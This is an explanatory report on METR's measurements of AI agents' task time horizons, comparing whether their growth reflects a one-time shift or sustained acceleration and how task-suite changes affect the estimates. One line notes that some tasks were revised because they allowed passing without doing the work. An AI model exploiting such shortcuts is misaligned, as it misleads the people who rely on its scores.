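# One-time shift or sustained acceleration in the growth of AI agents' time horizons

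## What a time horizon measures and why its growth rate is in dispute

The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. It used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three to four and a half months. Researchers looking at the same data disagree on whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a terminal or a code editor, that let it work through a task in many steps. The data come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. METR estimates an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to complete the tasks on which the agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a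 skilled person two hours.

The number refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its estimates. A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

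### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of a list of four file names. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that infers how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

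METR times people on its tasks. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, and its own staff did the very short tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. This suits times that vary by multiples, because one very slow person raises a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. METR drops failed attempts, partly because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. If a task has no usable human time, someone estimates one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that such estimates cover 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the January 2026 version of the suite. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

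The people timed on these tasks are skilled in their field but new to the particular job. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore best thought of as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Next, the agents attempt each of the same tasks about eight times, with the same instructions and tools. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the score a competent person achieved.

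For each model METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and *β* are those that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Each task from a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, which keeps large families from dominating the fit.

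If a hypothetical model has a horizon *h* of 120 minutes and a slope *β* of 0.8, its odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. On a 30-minute task, the odds are 4^0.8, or about 3 to 1, a 75% chance. On an eight-hour task, they are about 1 to 3, a 25% chance. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. METR's (2026) research note on its modelling assumptions gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or about 21 minutes for this model.

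That gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at nearly the same rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a rule of thumb that if horizons double every seven months, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after they reach 50%.

The smooth curve hides differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore reflects partly which tasks a model can do and partly how reliably it does them.

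Any single horizon estimate is rough. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The resulting range has usually been about a factor of two either way, and it widens once a model passes most of the long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic, the original suite gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months after it appeared, advised readers not to care whether a new model sits 10% or 20% above the last one. By May 2026 METR was labelling TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented an update with far longer tasks.

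### From horizons to a doubling time

METR calculates the growth rate separately from the horizons. It plots the horizon of each leading model against the model's release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits the best straight line through the points. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so if the points fall along a straight line, that pattern is not an artifact of the estimation method.

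A doubling time of *D* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) a year. Small differences in *D* compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | about 35 times |
| 4.5 months | about 6.3 times | about 260 times |
| 3.5 months | about 11 times | about 1,250 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | about 4,100 times |

The dispute is about the growth rate and hardly at all about any one model's horizon, because errors in the growth rate change forecasts much more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, closing that gap would take 4.8 years. It would take another 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were only half as long, but another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. At 3.5 months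 per doubling, closing the gap would take about two years and four months in total.

The slope is also measured more reliably than the horizons themselves. If a suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together and the slope stays about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, carrying the uncertainty in the human times all the way through. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data do not allow a test of this.

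### The 2025 result and the hint of something faster

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, over the six years from 2019. A later revision, which included OpenAI's o3, changed the estimate to 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

The team's early exploratory work already showed signs of faster growth. It covered only models from 2023 and 2024, and the estimated doubling time depended heavily on which ones were counted: about six months for the whole set and about three for the 2024 models alone. The estimate was too unstable to extrapolate from safely, so the team wrote 66 very short tasks, easy enough for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to pass some of them, and extended the trend back to 2019. The model o3 was well above this longer trend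 (p = 0.006, meaning that a gap so large would be rare if the old trend still held). But only seven leading models dated from 2024 or later, and the paper left open whether the faster pace was real or noise.

AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon around mid-2029 if the long-run trend continued, but in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster 2024–2025 trend did.

Data from more models has since strengthened the hint but hasn't made it easier to interpret. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) fits a single trend to all models since 2024 and finds a doubling time of 89 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had earlier split the data from the older task suite by year and found doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with 210 historically. The single trend looks like a one-time change of pace, while the yearly figures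 look like a doubling time that is still falling. Each period has too few models to rule out either description.

Forecasters have had to choose a growth rate despite the dispute. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra was unsure whether the pace had really changed and raised the figure slightly, to 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

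### What changed in training around 2024

Much of the disagreement concerns a change in how AI companies train their models. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which is called *pretraining*. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies had used RL for years to make chatbots more helpful, with scores based on human ratings.

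OpenAI gave RL a larger role in training o1, which it released in preview in September 2024. It used RL to teach the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and models trained this way became known as *reasoning models*. OpenAI followed with o3, other companies built their own reasoning models, and developers used more RL with each generation.

RL on *agentic tasks* applies the same method to a model's actions rather than only its answers. The model might get a broken program and a terminal. It reads files, edits code, runs the program, looks at the error and tries again, perhaps over dozens of steps. The model often gets a score only at the end, when the tests pass or fail, and nobody has to tell it which steps were good. Over many attempts, training strengthens habits that tend to end in a pass, such as checking the work before handing it in.

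RL takes a huge number of attempts, and each one needs a score. Code and mathematics are natural places to begin because a computer can run a test or check an answer against the known one in moments, at almost no cost. RL is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which it takes from MIT Technology Review.

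METR's original tasks fall on the easy side of that divide, since they too have automatic scorers. The METR author who warned against over-reading the horizons made the same point about the tasks, saying that anything a computer can grade can also be used to train models with RL. A company could therefore have trained its models on many similar tasks without ever having seen METR's.

Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that RL on agentic tasks might explain the faster growth since 2024. They said growth could stay above the old trend as companies do more of this training, if it lengthens horizons with less computing power than pretraining needs. They said growth could also slow, if companies have been making the easiest improvements first and those run out.

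## The possible shapes of growth, defined and compared

The rival forecasts are easiest to compare by counting doublings. If the best available model has a time horizon of $H_0$ today, the best model *t* months from now will have a horizon of

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{\,n(t)}$$

where *n*(*t*) is the number of doublings in between. A steady exponential with a doubling time of *D* months gives *n* = *t*/*D*, a straight line. METR's logarithmic plots are in effect plots of *n*, so a bend in the line means that the doubling time has changed. At any moment, the doubling time is 1 divided by the slope of *n*.

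### Five departures from a steady exponential

In these formulas, *D* is the old doubling time, *d* is a shorter one, and growth leaves the old trend at *t* = 0.

| Shape | Doublings after *t* months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Level jump | $t/D + J$ | stays at *D* |
| Temporary speed-up | $t/d$ until month *e*, then $e/d + (t-e)/D$ | falls to *d*, returns to *D* in month *e* |
| One-time shift | $t/d$ | falls to *d* and stays there |
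| Sustained acceleration | for example $\ln(1-\alpha t/d)\,/\,\ln(1-\alpha)$ | keeps shrinking |
| Saturation | $\log_2\!\big(c\,/\,(1+(c-1)\,2^{-t/d})\big)$ | lengthens without limit |

*J* is the number of doublings gained at once, *α* is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before, and *c* is the ceiling divided by the starting horizon.

A level jump brings every later milestone forward by *J* × *D* months and leaves the doubling time unchanged. A temporary speed-up has the same lasting effect, but spread over time. Suppose horizons double every four months for two years, then return to doubling every seven. The fast phase produces 6 doublings, where the old trend would have produced 3.4. From then on, horizons are about six times as long as they would have been, and they stay 18 months ahead of the old trend. After a one-time shift, the lead keeps growing for as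 long as the new rate lasts.

Saturation means that the horizon follows an S-curve towards a ceiling. The curve looks exponential while the ceiling is far away, and its doubling time has only risen to 2*d* when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Its fitted S-curve passes the halfway point in June 2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, which implies a ceiling near four hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is well past that, though there could still be a higher ceiling.

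### A worked example

Suppose the best model has a horizon of five hours, roughly the position in January 2026. Under sustained acceleration, let the first doubling take four months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take

$$t = 4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 4 \times \frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} = 40\,(1-0.9^n)$$

months. Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln(1 − *t*/40) / ln 0.9. However large *n* becomes, *t* never gets past 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 40 months.

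| Shape, starting from 5 hours | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 7-month doublings | 16 hours | 54 hours | 177 hours |
| Level jump of one doubling, then 7-month doublings | 33 | 108 | 353 |
| Temporary speed-up: 4-month doublings for a year, then 7-month | 40 | 131 | 431 |
| One-time shift to 4-month doublings | 40 | 320 | 2,560 |
| Sustained acceleration: first doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 52 | 2,070 | 19 million |
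| Saturation: 4-month doublings at first, ceiling of 80 hours | 28 | 65 | 78 |

After a year, the time horizon is 40 hours under the one-time shift and 52 hours under sustained acceleration. That gap is well within METR's usual margin of error for a single model, and the two paths don't differ by a factor of two until month 17. By month 24, the horizon is about two working months under the one-time shift and a full working year under sustained acceleration. The temporary speed-up is even harder to recognise in time, because it is identical to the one-time shift until it ends.

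The 10% figure strongly affects the projection but has little data behind it. At 5%, the horizon would be 45 hours after one year and 620 after two, and would become infinite in month 80. At 20%, it would be 86 hours after one year and infinite in month 20. One of the models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, used the 10% rule. titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by *α*, whatever the starting horizon. When a reader cut the forecast's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman coding was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

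### What "it was only RL" leaves open

Even if RL caused the entire speed-up since 2024, we could not infer the shape of future growth from that alone.

RL may fix weaknesses that can be fixed only once, which would lengthen horizons by a limited factor. In samples of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. If most of the gains are of this kind, they will run out and the doubling time will return to seven months, making the speed-up temporary.

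If RL instead keeps producing gains as companies scale it up, the faster rate lasts, which titotal calls "a faster exponential regime". In the worked example, both readings give a time horizon of 40 hours after one year. After three years, the one-time shift gives 431 hours (about two and a half working months), while the sustained acceleration gives 2,560 hours (about fifteen working months).

A return to seven months also assumes that whatever drove growth before 2024 is still working. Ge and colleagues doubt this. They treat a model's horizon as its base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve, and they suggest that base capability has already begun to level off. Gains from RL would then have masked a slowdown, and the doubling time would rise well past seven months once those gains ran out.

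### Three kinds of acceleration

A shrinking doubling time doesn't have to lead to infinity. The outcome depends on how it shrinks. The three curves below all start from five hours with a doubling time of 4.2 months, and at first that doubling time shrinks at the same pace in all of them. (The third is the 10% rule drawn as a smooth curve. It starts slightly above four months because the doubling time is already falling during the first doubling.)

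| Rule | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | Infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month (quadratic in the log) | 48 hours | 850 hours | 27,000 hours | never |
| Doubling time shrinks by a fixed fraction each month (double exponential) | 50 | 1,120 | 74,000 | never |
| Doubling time shrinks by a fixed fraction with each doubling (hyperbolic) | 52 | 2,070 | 19 million | month 40 |

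The hyperbolic curve pulls away because each doubling of the horizon cuts the doubling time by 10%, so the cuts come faster as the doublings do. The horizon is 5 × (1 − *t*/40)^(−6.6) hours, which grows about 96-fold each time the number of months left until month 40 halves.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sorts such curves by how the speed of improvement depends on the level *A* already reached. If the speed is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to *A* log *A*, growth is double exponential and never becomes infinite. If it is proportional to *A*^*r* with *r* above 1, growth is hyperbolic and becomes infinite at a finite date. The 10% rule corresponds to an *r* of about 1.15. Ord also gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Continuing that pattern gives roughly *e*^(0.05*t*²), the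 quadratic case, even though the growth looks explosive.

Very similar data can therefore support very different forecasts. titotal fitted a quadratic and a hyperbolic curve to METR's horizons and found a negligible difference in fit, yet by 2030 the quadratic curve had reached a few months and the hyperbolic curve had reached infinity. The drop in doubling time that ryan_greenblatt found between 2024 and 2025 can also be extrapolated in two ways. If the doubling time falls by a fixed percentage each year, the horizon never becomes infinite, but if it falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling, the horizon becomes infinite within about three years.

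An infinite time horizon makes sense under METR's definition. An agent has one if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length. Ord compares the time horizon to a machine's average time between failures, which goes to infinity when the failure rate reaches zero. An agent with an infinite horizon could still be poor at skills that the tasks don't test.

### Growth per month and growth per unit of compute

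The shapes so far describe growth over calendar time, but the resources that go into training have been growing too. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that it grows about tenfold a year, through better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms. The pace of the time horizon is then a product of two factors:

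$$\frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{year}} = \frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{tenfold increase in effective compute}} \times \frac{\text{tenfold increases}}{\text{year}}$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a seven-month doubling time means that the time horizon doubles 1.7 times for each tenfold increase. A four-month doubling time requires three doublings a year. That could happen if each tenfold increase produced three doublings, or if each still produced 1.7 but effective compute grew about 56-fold a year.

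*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the compute OpenAI spent on research and training from 2018 to 2025 with the time horizons of its models. It finds that both grew roughly exponentially and derives a model in which the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. In that model, an investment boom can shorten the doubling time without any acceleration per unit of compute, and the doubling time lengthens again when the boom ends. Sustained acceleration would require compute to grow ever faster, which is difficult to keep up. Kwa and colleagues note that the training compute of leading models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they are unsure whether there is capacity for many more tenfold increases within five years.

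The calendar trend can also hide acceleration. If growth in effective compute slowed from tenfold to fourfold a year while the yield rose from 1.7 to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon per tenfold increase in compute, the doubling time would stay at seven months.

In practice the two factors are hard to separate, because researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If RL lets a model reach the same horizon with a tenth of the compute, one analyst can count the gain as a tenfold rise in effective compute and another can count it as a higher yield. A claim about acceleration per unit of effective compute means little unless we know which benchmark was used to measure efficiency.

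### When several shifts follow one another

A series of one-time shifts is the hardest case to classify under these definitions. Strictly, the 10% rule is such a series, with a small shift after every doubling, and fewer, larger shifts can produce almost the same curve. For example, the doubling time could be 3.6 months for about the first 11 months, 2.6 months for the next 8, and 1.9 months for the 6 after that. Over those two years, the horizon would stay within 9% of the curve that becomes infinite in month 40, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish the two. But if there are no more shifts, the horizon keeps doubling every 1.9 months and never becomes infinite.

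A single shift can look like sustained acceleration if it happens gradually. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, joins an old exponential *X* to a faster one *Y* with the formula (*X*^*a* + *Y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). A large *a* makes the switch abrupt, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. When *a* is 1, the formula is just *X* + *Y*. If *X* doubles every seven months and *Y* every four, the doubling time of that sum takes about five years to fall steadily from 6.5 months to 4.2, then levels off near four.

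Temporary speed-ups can also follow one another. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes "logistic escalation", a model in which ever shorter and steeper S-curves lead towards a singularity. A levelling-off in the gains from RL would therefore not refute sustained acceleration, since a steeper S-curve could come next. The levelling-off might also be only apparent. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) warns that a short stretch of a noisy exponential can look like an S-curve, which disappears when the data cover a longer period.

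Economic historians have the same problem with world output, which has grown much faster in recent centuries than in earlier millennia. Hanson describes it with three exponentials, with output doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* likewise concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. One reader replied that three exponentials should fit better even if they are wrong, because they have more adjustable parameters. Another found that argument only mildly compelling and gave more weight to concrete accounts of what caused each change.

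Whether a run of shifts in AI would be one process or many also depends on their causes. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time depends on the level already reached, while the timing of unrelated inventions does not. So the test is whether the next shift would have come sooner if AI agents had become capable sooner. It would have if agents did much of the research behind it, but not if people found the new method unaided and it would have worked just as well on weaker models.

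In a middle case, each shift has its own cause but depends on earlier growth. Hanson suggests that an economy may have to reach a certain size before a faster mode of growth is possible, or that the chance of discovering one may rise with size. RL may be an example, since Ge and colleagues note that reasoning can't exist without a strong base model.

One such link isn't enough for sustained acceleration, which requires repeated shifts. If a shift arrived every two years and each cut the doubling time by the same fraction, growth would be roughly double exponential. Time horizons would reach infinity at a finite date only if the shifts arrived at ever shorter intervals, with no lower limit. Ord thinks this is very unlikely for AI systems that help to build their successors, because each round of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. Ord finds it more plausible that growth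 would accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then continue as a faster but steady exponential once they can't get any shorter.

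## How large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from the measure

Time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. Estimates of the recent doubling time range from 89 to 135 days, compared with roughly 200 days for the earlier years. The estimates depend on the tasks and starting dates that analysts chose, as well as on the models themselves. Several flaws in the measure could exaggerate the speed-up, but none can account for all of it.

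METR published doubling times for three overlapping periods when it replaced its original suite, TH1, with TH1.1. The table lists these along with ryan_greenblatt's split by year and METR's November 2026 figure. The 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gave them.

| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) |
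| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days |
| TH1.1, with TH1 estimates before 2023 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| TH1, split by year | 2024 only | about 185 days |
| TH1, split by year | January–August 2025 | about 135 days |
| November 2026 update, with longer tasks | recent leading models | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

On both suites, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single change of pace around 2024, because the periods overlap and a fit that starts in 2023 averages a slow year with the fast ones after it. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fit the TH1.1 data about equally well.

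The yearly figures don't overlap, but both are longer than the 109 days that METR found on TH1 for all models since 2024. Part of the gap comes from fast growth after August 2025, which the yearly split was too early to include. The split may also miss some growth because a jump in horizons between the last model of 2024 and the first of 2025 would count towards neither year.

### Growth from one model to the next

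Comparing pairs of models shows where these answers come from. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. The table gives doubling times calculated from METR's estimates, including its estimates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds in both columns.

| From | To | Days per doubling, TH1 | Days per doubling, TH1.1 |
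|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 203 | 222 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 554 | 828 |
| GPT-4o | o3 (April 2025) | 101 | 74 |
| o3 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 204 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 102 | 188 |

The individual rows are unreliable, especially the short ones, because each horizon could be off by a factor of two. Still, on both suites GPT-4o was only slightly ahead of GPT-4, which had come out 14 months earlier. A fit that starts in 2024 therefore begins at a low point, and some of the fast growth that follows is catching up to the earlier trend.

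If GPT-4's horizon on TH1.1 had kept doubling every 210 days, the best models would have reached about 14 minutes by May 2024, but GPT-4o reached only about five. If growth up to Opus 4.5 is measured from 14 minutes instead of five, the doubling time is 125 days instead of 93. Growth is still much faster than the old trend, but the speed-up is noticeably smaller.

The last two rows show that a handful of recent models is an unreliable basis for detecting acceleration. From one row to the next, the doubling time halves on TH1 but gets longer on TH1.1, even though the models are the same and only the way METR tested them changed.

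### What changing the tasks did

To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made estimates at the top of the scale more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

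METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for the November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models and the estimate for the latest one changed little. But the new tasks lowered the estimates for the models in between, so growth looks slower before GPT-4 and faster afterwards. The speed-up therefore looks larger, although the total growth in horizons is about the same.

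The drop in doubling time from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024 also comes mainly from the start of that period. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on TH1 to about five on TH1.1. Calculated from GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 alone, the doubling time is 113 days on TH1 and 93 on TH1.1, close to METR's fits to all the models. About 85% of that 20-day difference comes from GPT-4o's lower time horizon, and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher one.

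METR changed its software for running agents as well as its tasks, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software. But the difference in GPT-4o's scores was statistically significant, and GPT-4o has a large influence on the trend since 2024.

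The TH1.1 doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because, as METR points out, the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

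A doubling time depends on the task suite as well as the models. The move to TH1.1 changed the recent estimate by 20 days, so a difference of that size between two suites is weak evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down.

### The 2026 estimates

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, which implies a doubling in about two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the horizon had barely grown since Opus 4.5, and at the upper end it had doubled about every three weeks.

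The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

The method of analysis also matters more at this end of the scale. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The mistake had therefore exaggerated growth, but only slightly, because a 20% change is about a third of a doubling and Opus 4.6's horizon was about seven doublings longer than GPT-4o's.

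In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, along with its warning about estimates above 16 hours. It also listed notable models without an estimate, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the record for 2026 is incomplete as well as imprecise.

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale by adding the longer tasks of TH2 and a few tasks that require judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about one working week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article gives no interval or starting date for that rate.

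A rough check supports a rate in this range. A 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours. Even if GPT-6 Astra had come out on the day METR published its update, each doubling would have taken at most about 124 days. However, the comparison uses two suites, and most of the human times in the newer one are estimates.

If the doubling time had kept shrinking quickly, the November figure should have been below 89 days, but it was about 110. This is only slight evidence against sustained acceleration, because the 21-day difference is about the same size as the change METR caused in January by revising its tasks.

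### A range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult

METR's S-curve assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability of success depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, and a spline, a flexible curve, converts human time into difficulty.

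The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

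To test whether the extra flexibility was justified, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The spline models had better average scores than a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different methods gave nearly the same success curves. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that some kind of spline would be better than its two-parameter curve, but had kept the simpler method partly because it was easier to understand.

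The best models crossed the flat range around the time of the apparent speed-up. On TH1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, GPT-4o had one of about five minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. Even if ability had improved steadily throughout, horizons would have risen sharply as models passed through this range, so the plot would have shown a speed-up.

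In the most extreme case, time horizons would rise from 2 to 30 minutes without any improvement in ability. The remaining growth is 5.9 doublings from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 2 minutes, and 4.6 from 30 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Spread evenly over the seven years between those models, these 10.5 doublings would take 243 days each. The total growth since 2019 could then have happened without any speed-up in ability.

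The timing rules this out. If it were true, horizons beyond 30 minutes would also double every 243 days, and going from one hour to 12 hours would take about 870 days. The actual gap, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, was 346 days, or 97 days per doubling. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise, but the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was still only 113 days. All of this growth was above one hour, where difficulty does rise steadily with task length.

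The flat range also affects METR's plot less than this extreme case suggests, because METR fits a straight line, which averages over the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from their own model, before converting those abilities into human time. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's plot is therefore already close to a plot of ability, and it still gets steeper. Horizons calculated with the spline would rise even more abruptly around 2024.

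The same problem could return at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond the roughly 30 hours that the current tasks cover. If difficulty barely rises with task length somewhere above that, horizons will jump again without any change in the pace of improvement, and if it rises steeply, growth will appear to stall.

### Errors in the human times

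When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in human task times to METR's analysis, the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Even so, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

If one model's horizon rises by 28% and another's by 47%, the ratio between them changes by only 15%, or 0.2 doublings, which is small compared with the seven doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. Even a 10% error in the doubling time would only change 89 days to 80 or 98, and the old rate would still be about half as fast.

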